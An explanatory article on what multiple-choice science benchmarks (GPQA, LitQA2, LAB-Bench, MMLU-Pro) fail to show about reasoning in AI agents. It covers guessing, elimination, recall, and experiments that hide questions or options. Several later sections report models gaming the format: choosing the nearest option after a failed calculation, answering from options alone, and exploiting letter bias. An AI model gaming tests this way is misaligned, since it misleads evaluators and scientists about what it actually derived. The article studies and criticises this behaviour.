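# What multiple-choice benchmarks miss about reasoning in scientific AI agents

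## How a multiple-choice science benchmark is built and read

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many AI systems to compare their results. Science benchmarks have often been multiple-choice exams. The system receives a question with a few possible answers, returns the letter of one, and gets a mark if that letter matches the answer key. Developers and independent evaluators quote the percentage of marks as a measure of scientific reasoning. However, the percentage depends only on the letters, and a system can choose the correct letter without reasoning about the science.

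Many of the systems that now take these tests are scientific agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools (literature search, a code interpreter, laboratory instruments) to carry out research tasks. The software that prompts the model, runs the tools and returns the results is called the scaffold. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) describes this type of system as a language model combined with outside tools, simulation and iterative reasoning.

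PaperQA2, an agent from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, answers questions from the scientific literature. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the four tools its model uses. One turns the question into keywords and fetches papers. Another ranks passages from those papers, and a language model then summarises each passage and scores its relevance out of ten. A citation tool follows references backwards and forwards from the most relevant papers, and an answering tool writes a reply from the best summaries. The model chooses the order and can go back to search again. Accuracy fell when the team made it follow a fixed sequence of steps instead. The agent used 14.5 papers per question on average, so answering one multiple-choice question can involve a lot of searching and reading.

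### From a paper to a question

The same team wrote LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions on recent biology. They report that, for each question, an expert took a paper from the previous 36 months and looked for a finding that appeared in the main text but not in the title or abstract. The expert then wrote the question, called the stem, and the correct option, called the key. The team asked for questions that required some reasoning within the context of the paper, and ruled out those that merely repeated one of its sentences.

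The wrong options, called distractors, have to look reasonable, so the writers took them from elsewhere in the paper (other genes it discusses, for instance) or from their own knowledge of the field. They occasionally tried draft questions on ChatGPT to make sure that existing models could not answer them easily, and sometimes asked it for plausible wrong answers. They also searched Google Scholar to check that the decisive sentence was not trivial to find.

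Suppose a paper describes an enzyme from a cold-water bacterium. The researchers altered the enzyme in four ways and measured each version's activity at 20 °C and 60 °C. The abstract mentions only that they studied heat tolerance. A question writer might produce this stem: *Which change let the enzyme keep the largest share of its 20 °C activity at 60 °C?* The system under test sees the stem and the four changes. The activity figures are in the paper, and the question writer calculated the last column by dividing them.

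| Option | Change to the enzyme | Activity at 20 °C | Activity at 60 °C | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Removing its calcium-binding site | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| B | Adding a disulfide bridge (a bond that ties two parts of the protein together) | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| C | Replacing a buried leucine with glycine | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| D | Cutting off the last twelve amino acids | 60 | 6 | 10% |

The key is B. Option A is the most tempting distractor because that version of the enzyme has the highest absolute activity at 60 °C, and anyone who compares the values in the 60 °C column without dividing will choose it.

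### GPQA and LAB-Bench

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is the best-known science benchmark of this kind. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. A person with graduate training should be able to work out the answers without finding a particular paper, unlike in LitQA2. "Google-proof" refers to a test of the questions on people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight.

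Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts got right. Some sources, including *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, give the experts' 65% and the non-experts' 34% as scores on Diamond. Neither figure can be right for the subset, because the selection rule raises the experts' score well above 65% and caps the non-experts' score at a third.

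LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, came out of FutureHouse in 2024 and is closer to what a working biologist does in a week. Its makers look back on it in Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, the paper on its successor, which largely replaces the options with open answers. The original had these parts:

| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Find a specific result in the research literature |
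| SuppQA | Find information in a paper's supplementary files |
| FigQA | Interpret a scientific figure, supplied as an image |
| TableQA | Interpret a table, supplied as an image |
| DbQA | Look up entries in biological databases |
| SeqQA | Analyse and manipulate DNA and other sequences |
| ProtocolQA | Find what went wrong in a laboratory protocol |
| CloningScenarios | Answer questions about realistic DNA-cloning projects |

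These scores can inform release decisions as well as rankings. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta used the LitQA part as one of the public tests in judging that releasing a coding model would be unlikely to add to catastrophic biological risk.

Unlike GPQA, LitQA2 includes the option "Insufficient information to answer this question" in every question. For a few questions, that option is the correct answer. For the rest, a system that chooses it has declined to answer. Skarlinski and colleagues therefore report both accuracy, the share of all questions that the system got right, and precision, the share it got right among those it chose to answer. PaperQA2 reached 66.0% accuracy and 85.2% precision, and chose "insufficient information" 21.9% of the time. Nine human evaluators who had or were studying for PhDs, given about a week and any search tools except AI, reached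 67.7% accuracy and 73.8% precision.

On LitQA2, the agent beat the human evaluators only in precision, since the difference in accuracy was well within chance. Judging from the human figures, people declined only about 8% of the questions, so part of the agent's lead in precision may come from abstaining on questions a person would have tried to answer.

The team also recorded how often the agent cited the paper each question came from. These citations are better evidence of how the agent reached its answers than the letters it chose, but they don't affect the accuracy figure.

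There is fair evidence that LitQA2 questions require a search. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reports that, on a version without answer options, GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% of questions correctly from stored knowledge and 70.3% with web search. This doesn't show how well the model would have done without search if it had seen the options.

### From letters to a score

The marking is mechanical. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent evaluator's page, describes the full procedure. The prompt contains the stem, the lettered options, an instruction to reason step by step, and a fixed wording for the final answer. A text-matching rule then finds the letter and compares it with the key, without checking any reasoning the model has written. In the version documented on Inspect's *GPQA* page, the instruction is to reply with only the letter. LitQA2 differs only in that a second language model extracts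 the letter from the agent's reply.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives no points on GPQA Diamond for a reply in the wrong format, so some models score below random guessing. Under such a rule, formatting can affect a model's score more than its knowledge of science does.

Top scores on Diamond have risen close to 100%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's table at 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%, and 26 models scored above 90%. Artificial Analysis has since measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

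These percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of questions. A score of 95.45% is 189 correct answers out of 198, and third place in the Vals AI table is a question and a half behind first. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.5 percentage points for 95% on 198 questions, so the order at the top means very little.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May. Vals AI has archived its GPQA leaderboard and no longer runs the test on new models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its composite index, while still praising it as "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation". Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists Diamond among legacy tests.

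All three gave saturation as the reason, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Saturation is a separate issue from whether the test measures reasoning. A test may measure what its makers intended, or fail to, whether or not it is saturated.

### Why the format spread

Open answers are hard to mark because people can phrase the same point in many ways. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. For a question *Q*, the marker must decide whether the response *R* belongs to the set *A*<sub>Q</sub> of all correct answers, which can be very large. A multiple-choice item avoids this by listing one member of the set, the key, among several incorrect answers, so the marker only has to check whether the chosen letter matches the key's letter.

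Such marking is fast, objective and easy to automate, whereas expert human markers are slow and expensive. A full run of Diamond on the top-ranked model in the Vals AI table costs less than $20 at the prices and response lengths listed there. Laurent and colleagues, who built LAB-Bench, call multiple choice one of the concessions they made to keep grading easy.

Schools made the same trade-off a century earlier. Frederick J. Kelly, an educator in Kansas, finished a dissertation in 1914 on how much teachers' marks varied. According to Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, Kelly wanted to make marking less subjective and quicker for teachers. One exercise in his reading test listed a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf, and told pupils to draw a line around the animal that is useful on the farm. Pupils got credit only for drawing a line around the cow, and those who underlined the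 word instead got none.

Chandak and colleagues date the invention of the multiple-choice test to 1916, but library catalogues list Kelly's *The Kansas silent reading test* under 1915, and NEA Today (2020) reports that the credit eventually went to another psychologist, Arthur Otis. There was demand for such tests, as secondary enrolment in the United States had grown from 200,000 in 1890 to more than 1.5 million, according to The Japan Times' *Model T testing in the internet age* (2011). The US Army's mass testing of recruits in the First World War further encouraged testing, and the optical scanner changed testing practice in the second half of the century, according to *The History of Educational Measurement* (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025).

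Teachers objected from the start. In Davidson's account, they complained that the new tests rewarded memorisation over logic, and isolated facts over analysis.

### Four routes to the same letter

Their complaint also applies to machines, but "memorisation" covers several different things and is not the only alternative to reasoning. The cases below show different ways a system could answer B to the enzyme question and get full marks.

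**Derivation** means reaching the answer by inference from the question and the evidence supplied, and from here on "reasoning" is used in this sense. An agent that derives the answer finds the paper, reads the two activity columns, divides one by the other for each version of the enzyme and picks the largest result. It uses some stored knowledge, such as what a share is, but it has not stored the answer to the question.

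**Memorisation** means reaching the answer from stored text, and there are three kinds.

- *The item.* The question and its key were in the model's training data, perhaps because someone had posted the benchmark online. The model has only to reproduce the pairing of stem and answer. Exposure of this sort, in training or through live search, goes by the name of contamination.
- *The fact.* The model has never met the question, but it has met the finding, say in a review article which mentions that the version with the disulfide bridge kept 80% of its activity at 60 °C.
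- *The pattern.* The model has met neither. It has met a great many sentences in which "disulfide bridge" occurs close to "heat-stable", and B is the option that fits the familiar wording. It would choose B whatever the researchers had measured.

A scientist will not regard all three as equally bad. Remembering a published fact is a good way to answer a question about it, and Abram makes a similar point about search: an agent that recognises a solved problem and looks up the solution is doing what it should. The score becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict how the agent would handle an unsolved problem. Abram criticises closed-form tests because they often do not distinguish retrieval from reasoning. Relying on the pattern is the most worrying of the three, because it gives the right answer only when the usual phrasing matches the facts.

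**Elimination** means reaching the key by ruling out the distractors, without establishing that the key is correct. Options A, C and D each remove or weaken something that might help hold a protein together. An agent with some general biochemistry could reject all three on that ground and be left with B, without seeing any evidence about the disulfide bridge. The agent has reasoned, but only about the wrong options, and that reasoning would not help if the question were asked without options.

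**Guessing** blindly among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. If a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The 34% that non-experts scored on GPQA matches the expected score of people who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the others. Ruling out some options improves the odds, so an agent that can reject C and D has an even chance of choosing B. An "insufficient information" option discourages guessing only if the reader looks at precision. A wrong answer lowers accuracy no more than declining does, so on accuracy alone a guess is nearly always worth making.

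Real items allow such routes too. A sample question from GPQA, which both Vals AI and Inspect print, concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must pick the energy difference that would make the states clearly distinguishable, and the options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The derivation uses the uncertainty principle, which implies that a state lasting for a time τ has an energy uncertain by about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. The energy difference must be clearly larger than this uncertainty, and 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is the only option that is.

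A test-taker can also reach the answer without quantum physics. If a gap is wide enough to tell two states apart, any wider gap is too. Only one option can be correct, so it must be the largest.

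## Why a correct choice does not show how it was reached

Examiners have long tried to work out from a multiple-choice score how much the test-taker knew. Their standard method is the correction for guessing. It works backwards from the formula for a mixture of knowledge and blind guessing, which for a derived share *d* and *k* options per question gives an expected accuracy of

*d* + (1 − *d*)/*k*

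and anyone who knows the accuracy can solve for *d*. Examiners use an equivalent rule, which Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. They take the number of right answers and subtract *W*/(*k* − 1), where *W* is the number of wrong ones. Someone who guesses blindly at four-option questions gets about one right for every three wrong, so taking off a point for every three wrong answers cancels the expected gain. An agent with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones has a corrected score of 60.

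This figure is right only if test-takers either know an answer or guess at random among all the options. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, listed partial knowledge and the elimination of wrong options among the things that weaken this know-or-guess model. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called its assumption "usually totally implausible".

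Two imaginary agents show how much can go wrong. Both take the same 100 four-option questions, and the table gives their expected results.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Derives the answer | 60 questions | 20 questions |
| Recalls the answer | none | 20 questions |
| Rules out two options and guesses between the others | none | 60 questions (30 right) |
| Guesses among all four options | 40 questions (10 right) | none |
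| **Score** | **70** | **70** |
| Score after correction for guessing | 60 | 60 |
| Score with the options removed | 60 | 40 |
| Score with the options removed and recall blocked | 60 | 20 |

The last two rows assume that nobody guesses an answer correctly without seeing options. The correction gives the right result for Agent A, but credits Agent B with three times as many answers as it derived, because it does not remove the points earned by elimination. In one of Frary's examples, a test-taker who knows none of the answers rules out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. The expected result is five right and ten wrong, which leaves 1⅔ points after correction.

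An agent could derive fewer answers than Agent B and still score 70%. If it recalled 40% of the answers, narrowed the rest to two options and guessed, it would score 70% on average without deriving anything. Another agent could derive 70% of the answers and choose a tempting distractor on every remaining question. A score of 70% is therefore compatible with any derived share from zero to 70%.

If every agent answers every question, the correction for guessing can't change their ranking either, because, as Frary points out, the corrected scores are then a linear transformation of the raw ones.

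### Choosing an answer and producing one

Even without guessing, people can recognise answers they can't produce. Frary's example is a spelling test, on which scores tend to rise when the examiner offers a choice of spellings instead of dictating the words. Examiners can't predict the size of the rise from theory, so Frary concludes that they have to measure it.

Chandak and colleagues make the difference precise by imagining three perfect devices. One chooses the correct answer from a list that contains it, one checks whether a proposed answer is correct, and one produces a correct answer from the question alone. The checker can do the chooser's job by checking each option in turn, but the chooser can't do the checker's job, because it would have to pick an option even if all of them were wrong.

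When a question has a single correct answer, a system that can always produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. A system that can only check answers could have to go through an enormous number of candidates to produce the correct one. When many answers are correct, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can draw two networks that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be hard. For a typical science question with one answer, though, choosing an answer is less demanding than checking or producing one.

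An item from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark with ten options per question, shows how the options can help a test-taker. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.9 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is zero. Chandak and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B, asked without options, answered 2.89, which is the change for the gas alone. The multiple-choice version does not include 2.89, so a test-taker who had made the same mistake would know something was wrong and could try again. Someone who had calculated nothing might notice that the correct answer, 0, is the only option without a unit.

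Cues like the missing unit can run through a whole benchmark. In a biology item from the same source, the key lists six parts of a cell and every distractor lists three. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of keys and distractors, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a system is given one option without the stem, and the option is equally likely to come from the keys or the distractors. The best possible rule for telling which kind it is will be right with probability (1 + δ)/2, or 70% if δ is 0.4.

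Nobody can measure δ directly for text. Chandak and colleagues note that a trained classifier gives only a lower bound, since a better one might find cues the first one missed. Their classifier scored well above chance on several popular benchmarks without seeing the questions.

A correct choice is weaker evidence that an agent derived its answer when other routes are more likely to produce the same choice. If derivation always gives the right answer and another route gives it with probability *c*, then by Bayes' rule a correct choice multiplies the odds that the agent derived the answer by 1/*c*. If the only alternative is a blind guess among four options, the odds rise fourfold. If the agent can rule out two options, or cues in the wording improve its chances equally, the odds only double. If the alternative is recall that works 95% of the time, the odds rise by about 5%, so a correct choice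 provides almost no evidence of derivation.

However, a model that succeeds without the stem may not be relying on shallow cues. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a question with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink on the list, or it could infer that the hidden question is about recycling and answer that. They regard only the first as a harmful shortcut, because in the second case the model has in effect answered the intended question. That seems fair for a test of general knowledge, but inferring the question is less reassuring when it concerns a particular experiment, because the model would have answered without any of the evidence.

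### What a single run cannot show

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, argue that in an important respect even a careful reader cannot tell how a scientific agent reached its answer from the trace of its reasoning, tool calls and results. They call an answer evidence-grounded if it follows what the data support. Such an answer should stay the same after an edit that leaves the evidence intact and reverse after an edit that reverses the evidence. If an edit removes the evidence, the agent should change its answer or report that the data do not settle the question.

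According to their proposition, for any trace and answer that an agent produces on the original data, there are two possible agents that would both produce that same trace and answer but would respond differently to some edited version of the data. A grader who sees only the original run therefore cannot tell whether the answer is evidence-grounded, even with the answer key.

Two agents can give the same correct answer to the enzyme question for different reasons. Suppose both open the file of activity figures, divide the activity at 60 °C by the activity at 20 °C, find that the version with the disulfide bridge kept 80% of its activity, and answer B. Then someone swaps the figures for B and C. One agent repeats the division and answers C. The other also repeats the division and sees the new result, but still answers B, perhaps because it associates disulfide bridges with stability.

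On the original file, the two agents wrote the same words, ran the same code and gave the same answer. A grader who saw only those runs must have given both agents the same verdict on whether the answer depended on the data. That verdict was wrong about one of them, because the agent that stuck to B did not base its answer on the data and the other agent did.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. An agent's choice depends on the data if the agent would have chosen differently given different data, and the original run contains no different data. The proof does not show how common it is for agents to stick to the same choice when the data change, or that traces are useless as evidence.

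The proposition is also slightly too broad. In Zhang and Li's set-up, the data can reach the answer only through the outputs of the agent's tools. An agent that never opens the file must therefore behave the same way whatever the file contains, and a grader can see from the trace that its answer did not depend on the data. A grader can thus sometimes use a trace to rule out dependence, but never to establish it. The same applies to questions without data files, such as those in GPQA, if the edit changes facts in the stem.

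Distinguishing an agent that derived its answer from one that didn't requires a second run on edited data. Zhang and Li use two edits so that they can also distinguish elimination from recall. If the figures for option B are removed from the file, an agent that derived B should change its answer or report the gap. An agent that works by elimination can still answer B, because the evidence against the other three options remains. If the figures are reversed instead, elimination leads to the new answer, while an agent relying on memory will tend to keep the old one. Zhang and Li call these patterns "consistent with recall or elimination" because they don't observe the reasoning itself. When they ran the test on real agents, fewer than half of the correct answers showed the pattern expected from derivation.

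### Validity for a particular claim

Psychologists, who also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits, treat the general problem as one of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. By this definition, a score can be valid evidence for one claim but not for another. Agents A and B both scored 70%, which is good evidence that each will get about 70% on similar four-option questions, but poor evidence of how they would do with a new dataset and no answer options.

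With a team of 29 experts, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid in this sense. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned a contested concept. Bean and colleagues suggest that when a concept has no agreed definition, it can help to state what it excludes. For example, repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. They also hold that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. A benchmark that defines reasoning this way but scores only the chosen letter does not measure reasoning as it defined it.

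### Recall and elimination as scientific skills

A defender of multiple choice can reply that recall and elimination are part of science. Chemists identify unknown compounds by ruling out candidates, and a biologist who had to derive every known fact would make little progress. Prior knowledge can also be a reason to doubt the data. If a file shows a well-known marker gene active in the wrong type of cell, it is reasonable to suspect that the file is mislabelled.

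Elimination on a multiple-choice test differs from elimination in research because the question writer has guaranteed that the correct answer is on the list. A test-taker who has rejected every option but one can therefore stop. A chemist identifying a compound has no such guarantee, and after rejecting three candidates still has to consider that the compound may be something nobody has thought of.

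The objection is to counting recall as reasoning. Zhang and Li's measure lets an agent use whatever it knows, as long as its answer still depends on the evidence. An agent that distrusted the file could also say so, which it could not do by choosing a lettered option.

### Distractors that reveal a belief

Physics teachers have a more sophisticated multiple-choice test, called a concept inventory. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, which Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) introduced in a paper of the same name. They had found that students arrive with commonsense beliefs about motion that conflict with Newton's laws and survive ordinary teaching. Their test makes students choose between the Newtonian answer and those beliefs. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) explains that the wrong options draw on years of research into what students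 think, unlike those in a teacher's own test.

In one question, a truck collides with a small car. According to *Observations on teaching first-year physics*, the typical answer is that the truck exerts more force on the car than the car exerts on the truck. A student who chooses this answer has not understood Newton's third law, by which the forces are equal. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) also reports correlations above 0.25 among a cluster of wrong answers to three of the questions.

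A test like this also makes right answers stronger evidence of understanding. Someone who follows familiar phrasing or intuition will tend to choose the misconception, so the chance *c* of choosing the correct answer without understanding can fall below the 25% or 20% of a blind guess. If *c* were 10%, a correct choice would multiply the odds of understanding by ten.

Using these inventories to test AI systems presents two difficulties. First, the well-known ones have been public for years, often with their answers, and a model that has memorised the key will not choose the distractors. Second, the distractors are based on research on students, who may make mistakes for different reasons than AI systems do.

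Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided the problem of publicly available questions by using a 21-question test on relative motion that had not appeared online. They gave each question 30 times to three models available in December 2025. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 scored 73% with its reasoning mode off and 85–86% with it on. These results are good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the questions, though the physics is standard textbook material.

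However, a model's wrong answer did not indicate the same problem as a student's. Students spread their errors over several distractors, while a model that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option nearly every time. Most of the models' failures came from misreading a drawing. On one question about adding velocities, GPT-5.2 was wrong in all 30 attempts, although about 84% of students got it right. The model had misread the drawing, but a teacher who interpreted its answer like a student's would have diagnosed a misconception about velocity.

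### Patterns over many questions

Agents are judged on many questions, but this only reduces errors from faults that vary from one benchmark to the next. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that many separate measurements of an ability should improve the estimate even if each benchmark has its own faults. If recall raises the score on all of them, however, averaging will preserve the error, and agents A and B would both still score 70% after a million questions.

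Patterns across repeated answers can distinguish the two agents. Suppose each agent answers every question twice, and guesses afresh each time. Agent A is right both times on 62.5% of the questions (the 60% it derives, plus a sixteenth of the other 40%). For Agent B the figure is 55%. Over many repetitions, the share of questions an agent always gets right would approach 60% for A and 40% for B, the same as their scores with the options removed. But repetition can't distinguish B's derived answers from its recalled ones, because both stay the same from run to run. The method also requires guesses to vary between runs, and the consistent errors that Tufino and colleagues found suggest that models may often choose the same option each time.

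Researchers can look for structure in benchmark scores with latent factor models, which psychologists use to explain results on many tests by a few underlying abilities. When Kearns fitted such a model to a large collection of language-model results, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Kearns's own statistical model, which treats size separately, fitted better and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately. But a larger language model may both remember more and infer more, so a factor extracted from accuracy alone could reflect either. Factor analyses of people's answers can also be hard to interpret. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) describes earlier analyses of right and wrong answers together, which failed to group the questions by the physics they required.

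Patterns in an agent's scores are most useful when the questions differ in something that affects only one way of reaching an answer. For example, if an agent does much better on findings published before its training data ends than on equally difficult later ones, recall is a likely explanation.

Zhang and Li's proof still applies to any number of questions, since two agents could agree on all the original data and differ on the edited versions. But correct answers can make one explanation much more probable than another. Suppose one agent derives every answer, another derives none, and both get ten questions right. If the second could only guess blindly and independently among four options each time, the ten answers together favour derivation by a factor of about a million. If it could recall each answer with 95% reliability, the factor is 1.7.

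## Experiments that hide the question or the answer options

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the answer options by hiding part of each test item. If they hide the question, any score above chance must come from the options and the system's memory. If they hide the options, the system can't eliminate choices or guess from a list, so it has to produce its own answer. Most of these experiments test a language model without the search and code tools of a scientific agent, so their results are only a rough guide to how agents behave.

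### Hiding the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three benchmarks: MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects; ARC, a set of school science questions; and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag.

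To explain the result, the team first tested for memorisation. They gave the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, or with blanks, in place of the options. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could then beat chance, and the models hardly ever did. Next the team showed each option on its own and asked whether it was correct. On MMLU and ARC the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they were comparing the options as well as recognising ones that sounded true.

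Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. They examined 43 ARC items on which Llama 2 had chosen the correct answer by way of a guessed question that made sense with the options. In 42% of these items, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

Prompting shows which cues a model already picks up. To measure how many it could learn to find, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions not used in training. The last column of the table corrects each score for blind guessing.

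| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the stem | Equivalent share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro, intended as a harder version of MMLU, has the biggest problem. It used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten, and the classifier seems to have learnt to tell the machine-written distractors from the other options. SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA that experts wrote with help from language models, has a similar weakness.

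These figures are better evidence about the questions than about the models that take the test. Without that training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can read the question may ignore cues in the options.

Newer models need no special training to do well when they see only the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models the options from medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded 26.8% of the time, and the weakest succeeded 9.3% of the time.

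Nananukul and Kejriwal treat a successful reconstruction as a sign that the model may have seen the question before, though they acknowledge that distinctive options can also give a question away. Either way, the ability to reconstruct questions can't account for most of the correct answers. Depending on the model, it correctly answered between 56% and 71% of all the questions in the usual format but could not reconstruct them.

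A choices-only score can also exceed chance because the model favors a letter that is correct for more than its share of the items. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on the options from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items. Ovcharov subtracts the score that a model's letter preferences would produce by themselves, which leaves Llama with half a percentage point.

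### Hiding the options

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 language models on questions from 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and compared five ways of presenting a question.

| Format | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Options only | See how much the options give away |
| Question and options together | Reproduce the usual test |
| Question only | Obtain a free response |
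| Question first, then the options once the model has finished reasoning | Keep the options out of the reasoning |
| One option replaced by "none of the above" | See whether the model needs the key to be on the list |

To put a number on the benefit of seeing the options, they define exploitation as

*E* = (*A*<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*k*) − *A*<sub>FT</sub>(*k* − 1)/*k*

where *A*<sub>MC</sub> is a model's accuracy when it sees the question and options together, *A*<sub>FT</sub> is its accuracy in free response, and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model gets 90% of four-option questions right, and 60% when the options are gone. Then *E* = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

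The formula can be rearranged as *E* = *A*<sub>MC</sub> − [*A*<sub>FT</sub> + (1 − *A*<sub>FT</sub>)/*k*], where the bracketed term is the score expected from knowledge plus blind guessing. In the example, that score is 70%. The options raised the model's accuracy by 30 points. Blind guessing would explain 10 of those points, and *E* is the other 20.

All models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they began to reason. *E* was generally largest for reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Reasoning models also scored higher when they saw only the options, and the weakest of them on that test beat the strongest of the other models.

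Comparisons of *E* between models need care because a strong model has less room to gain. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right in free response. With four options per question, guessing blindly on the questions it missed would take it to 83%, so its *E* could not exceed 0.17 however well it used the options. Among the reasoning models, the three with the highest *E* all had fewer than 14 billion parameters, and Raman and colleagues think this ceiling is part of the reason. They could compute *E* only for questions whose answers a program could check, such as numbers and formulas, so the size of the effect on a typical biology question is uncertain.

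A model that miscalculates can still answer correctly if it finds that its result is not among the options and picks the closest one. Raman and colleagues saw this in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. For the other models, the figure ranged from 18% to 86%.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes the same thing in a scientific setting. In free response, the models had to write a program whose result came within 5% of the correct value. When a program's result was far off, the same model often reached the same wrong value with the options available, then chose the nearest one and was marked correct, which is no use to a scientist who needs the number. In some replies, the model even stated that its computed value was not among the options.

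When a model answers incorrectly, the option it picks often doesn't match the mistake it made, according to the summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Tufino and colleagues found the same with their physics inventory.

The "none of the above" format tests whether a model depends on the correct answer being among the options. On four-option questions, the phrase replaced the correct answer a quarter of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. (Other researchers use a similar substitution to look for memorised questions.) With the question hidden, the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3, partly because they chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the task as a trick question.

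When the question was visible, most models scored 2 to 15 points lower than on the usual test. When the correct answer was missing from the options, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. It chose "none of the above" only 6% of the time when the correct answer was listed.

Raman and colleagues tested whether more and harder distractors stop models from answering from the options alone. They compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, adjusting for the number of options. Most models did worse with MMLU-Pro's options, but those without reasoning training still got 5% to 10% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The reasoning models did better with MMLU-Pro's options than the others did with MMLU's. Two Mistral models did better with MMLU-Pro's options than with MMLU's.

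Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier did considerably better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, most likely because training taught it the style of the machine-written distractors. A benchmark's options can therefore appear to reveal little about the answer when researchers prompt a model with them, but still contain cues that a model could learn in training.

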